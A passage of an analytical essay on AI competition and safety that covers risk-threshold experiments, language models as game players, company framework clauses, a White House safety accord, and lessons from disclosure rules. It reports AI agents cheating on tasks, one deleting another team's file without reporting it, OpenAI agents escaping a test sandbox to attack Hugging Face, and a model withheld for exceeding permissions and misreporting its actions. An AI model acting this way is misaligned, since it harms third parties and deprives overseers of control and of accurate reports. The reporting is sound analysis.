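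A player who pays the fair share of 20 units has 20 left. Paying nothing and letting the group fail leaves an expected 36 units when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiment no group reached the target at 10%, and half did at 90%. The failures at 10% made financial sense, but at 90% every member of a failing group would have been better off with an equal split that met the target.

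In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

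With the threshold fixed at 150, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, none did. Nine of the ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of catastrophe, which then occurred. Groups in this version bought 77 chips on average.

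Talking did not prevent failure in the groups that didn't know the threshold. Students in these groups pledged slightly more than those who knew it, 15.8 chips against 14.7, but 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to incentives, because a pledge is believable when the person making it would lose by breaking it. Even with a known threshold, one person could make a group fail. Two such groups did fail, and in each a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

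Communication has helped in other games where the threshold was known. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment with rich and poor players in which pledges greatly improved the chance of avoiding the loss, because the rich could signal that they would cover what the poor could not pay. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could share their feelings and expectations, though committed free riders ignored what the others shared.

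### How precisely people need to know the danger

The collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's game can be explained by each student's incentive to buy chips. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and all ten students plan to buy 15 chips. Anyone who buys one fewer saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that each student receives for every chip bought. The group gains €2 from the chip, but the buyer pays €1 and gets back only 20 cents, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

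By this reasoning, cooperation should return once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The success rates below are those reported by Hurlstone and colleagues, and the middle column follows from the prices in the game.

| Where the threshold could lie | Worth of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
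|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 150** | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 80% |
| **145 to 155** | €1.55 | 40% |
| **140 to 160** | €0.80 | 0% |
| **135 to 165** | €0.55 | 0% |
| **100 to 200** | €0.20 | 0% |

Cutting the uncertainty by 80% achieved nothing, and cutting it by 90% rescued fewer than half of the groups.

Hurlstone and colleagues found something similar when better information arrived late. Their 240 players, in groups of six, began the game knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range raised contributions. The share of groups that avoided the loss also more than doubled with that range, but with ten groups per condition the researchers did not consider the improvement reliable.

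Uncertainty sometimes does less damage than this. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same three researchers tested 750 people in groups of five. Uncertainty did not significantly change total contributions when the average threshold required about half of everyone's money, but it reduced them when the threshold required three-quarters. Uncertainty about a danger seems to matter most when avoiding the danger requires a large sacrifice, and many AI developers would describe giving up a lead that way.

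If developers behave at all like these players, establishing which capabilities make a model dangerous would be more useful than estimating exactly how bad a disaster would be. A rule that made developers publish their test results could help with that, but only if the tests separated dangerous models from safe ones quite sharply. Slightly better tests might change nobody's behaviour. Developers' safety frameworks set capability levels that call for stronger safeguards, but the companies choose those levels, and nobody knows how close they are to a real threshold. Where scientists can't locate the threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives directly, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did.

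The race game is another reason not to expect too much from making a danger visible. Its players could see their own risk as an exact percentage in every round, and they behaved the same whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. They had no threshold to coordinate around, and nobody else would suffer if their gamble failed.

The experiments differ from AI development in other ways. Climate players add to a common pool, so one person can make up for another's shortfall, whereas a single reckless developer might cause a disaster however careful the rest are. The stakes are also tiny. Players could win a bonus of at most £5 in the race game and lose about €15 in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Players also decide alone within minutes, while a company has a board, investors, lawyers and employees who can object, and it competes with the same rivals for years. Those differences could make a company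 more or less careful than a student, and the experiments don't show which.

### Language models as players

Language models cost little to use and can play thousands of games, so researchers have started using them in place of people. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a regulator, a developer and a user, with no communication between them.

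Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the Fernández Domingos and Han race and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so the result of such a study depends heavily on which model the researcher chooses. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but its choices apparently depended on different things. In a statistical analysis of what predicted each choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Each model also played much more uniformly than people did. The analysis sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. The human games included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two.

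Instructions moved the models far more than temperament moved people. Telling a model to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among the human players, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play. Some models may not follow the game at all: Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Pham and colleagues examined closely, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. (Larger models may well do better.)

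The shared-loss game produced a different mismatch. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, and four of the five paid in about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of them also paid when the risk was zero and paying had no benefit. Three of the models could usually identify which strategy would earn more at a given risk, yet kept contributing the same amount. An experimenter who tested a group of such models only at 90% risk would see them cooperate, but would not learn that the risk had no effect on their contributions. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found the same kind of gap in a prisoner's dilemma played on a network, where the models' overall results could look human although their individual decisions did not.

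Language models are therefore poor evidence about what executives or officials would do. They can still help researchers find flaws in a game before paying people to play it, and their behaviour matters in its own right if companies let AI agents make decisions. In Huynh and colleagues' games, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time. With one of the six replaced by a copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually paid nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

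## How AI companies have behaved under competition

AI companies have the investors, lawyers and large fortunes that the experiments left out. If competition left these companies no choice, those that sell similar models to the same customers should behave in much the same way.

### Cheating rates in one market

AI companies differ enormously on one measure, which is how often their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. The start-up Gray Swan includes a test of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way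 that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
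| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is too wide to be due to chance. Small gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself.

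Capability might explain some of the differences, because a more capable model can more often finish a task without cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a link between capability and cheating in its own tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend in either direction and concludes that training techniques substantially shape how often a model cheats.

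Size and price are harder to rule out, because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of fast, cheap models, while GPT-6.2 Astra is a flagship. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which covers most of the table's range, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its score. Comparing successive models in one line avoids part of this problem. Anthropic cut the rate from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 while facing much the same rivals, though the newer model is also more capable.

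Results also vary with the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in AISI's 475 runs per model, GPT-5.5 cheated 11.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time. That difference could easily be chance. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from four developers and found that one Claude model never took the available shortcuts. But Claude Opus 4.6, a different model, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a programming test, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). In Gray Swan's tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the best.

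Companies under the same market pressure can evidently build models that cheat at different rates. That doesn't prove that the worst performers chose their results, because a company may want an honest model without knowing how to train one. Cheating annoys customers, so a developer that reduces it improves its product. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that published scores will start a "race to the top", according to InternetUA's (2026) Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Companies might plausibly race to reduce cheating, but they are less likely to race to reduce flattery, which users enjoy, or to make any improvement that delays a launch.

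### A cancelled release

Restraint is better evidence of choice when a company gives something up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences.

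In August OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the resulting safeguards, including an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. About four weeks after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI released the model to a limited group of organisations, with wider access to follow within days.

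On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had commercial reasons to go ahead. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. But according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it had permission to do and one of whether it accurately reported its actions.

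GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results. The cancellation therefore delayed OpenAI's next flagship by less than two months, and GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime. Under the contest formula in Gan's model, a developer that finishes two months behind two tied rivals still has about a 30% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if it had kept up. The model's common rule requires a delay of more than four years.

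OpenAI also had a commercial interest in this decision. An agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did is a poor product, and a second attack on an outside company would have been expensive. Even so, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of test results, before any customer had complained. In 2025, by contrast, it had overruled its testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrawn the model only after release.

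*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning while calling for developers worldwide to slow down. But the company released another model, Claude Fable 5.1, at about the same time.

### When rivals were the reason

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and in March 2023 Anthropic began to offer Claude more widely, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Google had also largely kept its conversational models from the public. In January 2023 the New York Times reported on an internal Google presentation, prepared in response to ChatGPT, with a proposal to "recalibrate" the risk the company would accept in releasing AI. Google opened its chatbot Bard to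 users two months later.

Testing has also become quicker. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check a new model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to keep a competitive edge. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

The New York Times reported a more serious allegation on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the report but does not mention competition as the reason, so it is evidence that OpenAI neglected warnings, but not that competition was the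 cause.

In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. This remains the clearest case of a weakened promise because the company gave competition as the reason in writing. Stated reasons deserve some suspicion, though, because a company that wants to start earning sooner can blame its rivals, and one with a disappointing model can cite safety as its reason for not releasing it.

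### Framework clauses about competitors

OpenAI made its safety promises depend on other companies before Anthropic did. Its April 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

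Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser, because the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month has no explicit clause about competitors, but its definition of danger has a similar effect. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and its model would no longer do so once a rival had released an equally capable one. Even Anthropic's stricter policy of October 2024 included a note that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

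These clauses have a reasonable basis. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, strict safeguards on another company's equally capable model prevent little extra harm. The difficulty arises when several developers have the same clause. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 9, 8 and 3, and the first two follow OpenAI's rule. Both may lower their safeguards to just above 3, but no further, if they judge that the extra harm is small. The least careful company then sets the standard for all three, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared from pausing alone.

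OpenAI's requirement to announce any such change is a useful protection because it lets outsiders check whether the rival did what OpenAI says. But this works only if companies publicise changes to their frameworks, and they have not always done so.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said

Developers who lower their safeguards because others do might also slow down if others did, as Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei suggested at Davos in January 2026. Amodei had more doubts about enforcing a slowdown among countries than among companies. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to its adversaries, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

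Hassabis's willingness to pause if everyone else did, taken literally, fits an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. The two games differ in what a company would do if its rivals had already stopped and it was free to continue. Amodei's emphasis on enforcement points towards a prisoner's dilemma, at least between countries, because reliable inspection could be enough in an assurance game. But it also fits an assurance game in which each side doubts that the other sees the danger.

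The statements are weak evidence for either game because the executives gave up nothing by making them. In the earlier example of an assurance game, even a side that accelerates does better if its rival is careful. So a company that intended to race would still want its rival to believe that it favoured restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Talk can still help two sides coordinate if each already partly trusts the other, but neither can tell from talk alone which kind of opponent it faces. Neither executive has had to act on his words, because the condition they set has never been met.

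A sincere executive may also lack the power to keep such a promise. Basu describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. In September 2026, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," but it also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and shareholders who buy at that price will expect growth.

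### The White House accord

Later that month, competitors made a joint commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

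1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

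The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties for breaking it and no limits on how fast anyone may develop AI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies apparently may choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

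Gan concludes that the accord would not slow a race, because each company still chooses its own speed and has the same reasons to hurry. Turning the four layers into law would not change this.

Safer conditions could even encourage developers to hurry. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's baseline would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less danger, developers raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan calculates, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

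That leaves roughly two-thirds of the benefit, which is the best argument for the accord. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 44%, even with developers racing as fast as the model allows. If one developer alone slowed almost to a halt, the chance would fall only to 57%. A shared audit requirement also keeps a careful company from being the only one to bear the expense. However, the accord does not require anyone to spend more on safety, and the model does not predict how much an audit would improve it.

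As written, the accord also does little to help companies trust one another, which matters if they are in an assurance game. Each auditor reports to the audited company's own board, and the company need not show rivals anything. The regular meetings might do more, but American competition law makes it risky for rivals to coordinate. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A pact to slow research would probably face closer scrutiny, so executives who want one may need the government's permission as well as their competitors' agreement. Amodei's worry about foreign rivals would also remain, because all six signatories are American.

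### The missing comparison

This record is not enough to determine how much of the companies' behaviour was free choice. That would require comparing two cases that differed only in competitive pressure, such as OpenAI deciding about the same model, with the same test results, once with a rival close behind and once without.

The launch of ChatGPT is the closest thing to a test of how competition affects AI companies. Anthropic and Google had both held back chatbots before the launch, and both offered them to the public within about four months of it, which suggests that competition mattered. But both companies also learned from the launch that millions of people wanted a chatbot and that releasing one did not cause an immediate disaster. Those lessons might have changed the mind of a company with no competitors too.

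The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous for a different reason. OpenAI already had a very strong model on sale, so it was under less pressure to release another. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it has a large lead takes full precautions because it can do so without losing the race. OpenAI's caution could therefore reflect its values, its lead or both. A similar decision by a company that was struggling to catch up would be much stronger evidence that the caution was a choice.

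The known cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI spoke openly about the model it cancelled, while the accounts of rushed testing came mostly from insiders. Nobody outside the companies knows how many models passed their tests and went on sale on schedule, or failed and went on sale anyway. Developers already have most of the information needed to list every model they finished testing, with the results, the release decision and the nearest rival's position at the time. Such a list would let researchers compare how developers acted on similar test results under different amounts of competitive pressure.

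## What disclosure rules did in other industries

A law could require developers to publish such a list, but that might not make anyone safer. Restaurants, hospitals and chemical plants have been subject to disclosure rules for decades, and economists have measured some of the results.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who direct a research project on disclosure at Harvard, study what they call targeted transparency. The term covers rules that make organisations publish specified facts in a standard format in order to reduce a particular risk. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe an "action cycle" that such a rule has to complete. In condensed form it has four steps:

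1. The organisation publishes accurate facts that it would otherwise have kept to itself.
2. Somebody who can use those facts notices and understands them.
3. That person acts differently, for instance by eating somewhere else.
4. The organisation sees the change, or expects it, and alters its conduct in a way that reduces the harm.

People can also respond to disclosure in ways that don't help. American nutrition labels were meant to reduce heart disease and cancer. A shopper who uses them to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the labels without becoming healthier.

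Fung and colleagues rated the effectiveness of eight American disclosure policies. They rated company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage data highly effective, and nutrition labels, toxic-release reports and workplace chemical warnings moderately effective. They judged that reports of hospital errors and advance notice of factory closures had failed. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil extended the analysis to eighteen policies and concluded that such rules often fail or backfire. Since then, the most important evidence for one of the three policies rated highly effective has stopped holding up.

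### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county passed a law requiring restaurants to display in their windows the A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

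In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined restaurant inspection scores with tax records and hospital admissions. Before hygiene grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue had no relation to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B, and the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

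Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that people had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates they could trace. The researchers had wanted to build on that result for a trial in Seattle, and re-examined the Californian records using 26 years of hospital data instead of five.

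The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. Contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch, had made people ill across Southern California in the mid-1990s, and the outbreak was fading just as the grades arrived. Neighbouring Orange County never graded its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell just as far:

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
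|---|---|---|
| **1994** | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| **1997** | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| **1998** | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| **1999** | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made Los Angeles look unusually successful. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated fall in illness was about as large for these imaginary grades as for the real ones. The original method also relied on the assumption that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling while the other rose. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of the grades was close to zero.

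Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply published under the same title, stand by the original result. They agree that the fall is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The eggs are a better explanation. A spillover is normally weaker than the effect that produces it, but in 1998 the rate fell about twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also looked for spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

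The grades may still have improved health modestly, because the margin of error for compulsory grades in the corrected comparison runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so customers probably did respond to the grades, and restaurants had a reason to seek better ones. It is less clear whether kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil run, acknowledges evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and of inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

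Newer evidence supports the claim that customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on the site cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got the warning were less likely to get a second one.

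### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only using what was in the records. A surgeon who sees that a patient is frailer than the records show therefore has a reason to refuse the case.

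Suppose a surgeon has 100 candidates for surgery. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying and ten have a 20% risk, but the records don't show the difference. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected number of deaths is 3.8. If the surgeon refuses the ten, the published death rate drops from 3.8% to 2%. But if those ten have a 40% chance of dying without the operation, expected deaths among all 100 rise to 5.8.

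A study that follows only the patients who had surgery would count this as an improvement. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the problem by also tracking elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' choice of patients doesn't affect who is in this group. The paper then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

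After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, as measured by their hospital care in the previous year. Heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but only on healthier patients. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Deaths in that group rose by 0.8 percentage points, assuming the New York cards took effect only in 1993, by which time surgeons' names had come out. Assuming they took effect in 1991, the change in deaths was not statistically significant.

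The report cards also did some good, because more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the cards.

Later evidence is more mixed. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects on patients, though results vary widely between studies. One such review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, includes a study of Cleveland, where death rates fell no faster under public reporting than in the rest of the state. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, report modest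 improvements in some outcomes but continued avoidance of high-risk cases.

Scoring hospitals may have more effect when the public can see the scores. For a short time in the early 1990s, Pennsylvania's hospitals knew that the state was scoring them, but patients couldn't see the results. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, found that the death rate for bypass patients fell by only 0.05 percentage points as a result. They took this to mean that hospitals had neither improved their care nor turned away sick patients. One brief episode can't settle the point, but scoring hospitals without showing patients the scores seems to have changed very little here.

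### The Toxics Release Inventory

After a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, the US Congress passed a law in 1986 that required manufacturers to report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical each factory released into the air, water or ground. The law did not require them to release less.

In one study that Fung and colleagues summarise, companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures were published. Another study found that, of the 40 companies whose share prices fell most, 32 later cut their releases relative to revenue. On average they cut 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other companies in similar industries. Companies tend to look better after an unusually bad year anyway, but the gap is large.

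The national fall in reported releases also looks large, but the law applied everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare it with. The size of the fall is uncertain too. It was 78% between 1988 and 1995 in one study and a little over 50% between 1988 and 1999 in another, presumably because the studies counted different chemicals and factories.

A bigger problem is that the factories supplied their own figures. Fung and colleagues describe "paper" reductions, in which a company reported a lower number for the same pollution by changing its definitions or its method of estimating. Other companies switched to chemicals that were not on the list and may have been more toxic. Total toxic waste grew while reported releases fell. The inventory also measured releases in pounds, so a large release of a mild chemical looked worse than a small release of a deadly one, and newspapers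 ranked the "worst polluters" by weight. Fung and colleagues could not say whether public health had improved.

Ordinary citizens had little to do with whatever the inventory achieved. Most people didn't consult it when they chose a home or a job, and house prices didn't clearly respond to it. Executives reacted to the prospect of bad publicity and stricter laws, and some promised drastic cuts almost a year before the first figures appeared. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) report in *Targeting Transparency* that some water agencies also acted early when they had to disclose contaminants. Disclosure can therefore work without an attentive public, as long as the people in charge expect someone to criticize or regulate them.

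### Is mandated disclosure a failure?

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", a phrase that Ho and colleagues quote. They argue that lawmakers keep adding disclosure rules because they cost the government little and offend few people. They say that nobody has time to read all the disclosures, that most people don't want to study an unfamiliar subject before every decision, and that shortening the documents doesn't help much because complicated facts stay complicated. But they once described the Los Angeles grades as an effective "emblem of simplification", so the reanalysis weakens the best-known exception to their argument.

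Evidence from workplace chemical warnings also supports disclosure rules. Since the 1980s, American manufacturers have had to write safety sheets for hazardous chemicals, which employers must make available to workers. Researchers who checked 150 of these sheets found that only 11% were accurate in all four areas examined. In another study, workers understood about two-thirds of the contents. But employers also used the sheets, and in one survey 30% of them said they had switched to safer chemicals because of the information.

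Defenders of disclosure can concede most of the criticism of long documents and still argue that a message works if it is simple, allows comparison and reaches people when they are making a choice, which the Yelp study supports. They can also argue that disclosure works if companies dislike being measured enough to act first, as with the toxics inventory. Mortgage lending suggests that disclosure can also work through people other than customers. US banks must publish whom they lend to, by race, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers look at these figures, but campaigners do, and regulators consider them when a bank applies to merge with another.

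Fung and colleagues rate the mortgage rule highly effective, which seems generous. Home loans to Black borrowers rose by 94% between 1993 and 2000, but interest rates were low, the economy was strong, and most of the growth in minority lending came from lenders that the law behind those merger reviews did not cover. The case is better evidence of who uses disclosed facts than of how much the disclosure achieved.

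### What frontier AI lacks

The table compares three of these rules with a hypothetical rule that makes frontier developers disclose the catastrophic risks of their models.

| | Restaurant grades | Surgery report cards | Toxics inventory | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who produces the facts** | County inspectors | State agencies, from hospital data | The factories | Mostly the developers |
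| **Common measure** | A letter grade | Adjusted death rate | Pounds released | None agreed |
| **Can those at risk go elsewhere?** | Easily | Sometimes | Only by moving | No |
| **How often the harm occurs** | Hundreds of hospital cases a year | Regularly | Continuous exposure | No case so far |

Disclosures would be easier to review in frontier AI than in the restaurant industry because only a few companies build the most capable models. Los Angeles County had about 20,000 restaurants to inspect, whereas a small team of specialists could read everything that half a dozen developers published. But the most attentive readers may be the other developers, who could use a warning as a reason to speed up.

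Customers are unlikely to put pressure on AI developers. A company that buys an AI model to write software benefits from it, while the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model, much like people who live beside a chemical plant. Disclosure would have to work through regulators, investors, insurers or large buyers. The mortgage rule suggests giving these groups a decision to base on the disclosure, such as whether to approve a release or renew a contract.

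The facts are also hard to check. Fung and colleagues blame the failure of hospital-error reporting partly on the fact that few people are present when an error happens, and even the patient may not notice. Outsiders can repeat a published test on an AI model that is already on sale, but they can't easily tell how a developer treats a model that only its own staff use, or which tests it decided not to run. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for another policy when no agreed measure exists, when the risk is hard to communicate, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the rule. The first two conditions apply fairly well to catastrophic AI risk, and many governments lack the capacity to oversee such a rule.

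If a developer has to publish the results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities, the easiest way to get a clean record is to test less thoroughly, just as the easiest way for surgeons to get a low death rate was to refuse the sickest patients. A rule could guard against this by fixing the tests in advance and having somebody else run them. Gray Swan's cheating scores come close to this, because they are comparable and an outsider produces them.

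When disasters are rare, it is hard to tell whether a disclosure rule prevents them, whatever format the rule uses. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year between 1995 and 1999, and Ho and colleagues found that outbreaks make such figures so erratic that even a 20% fall is hard to detect. If a disclosure law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of going ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the law had worked.

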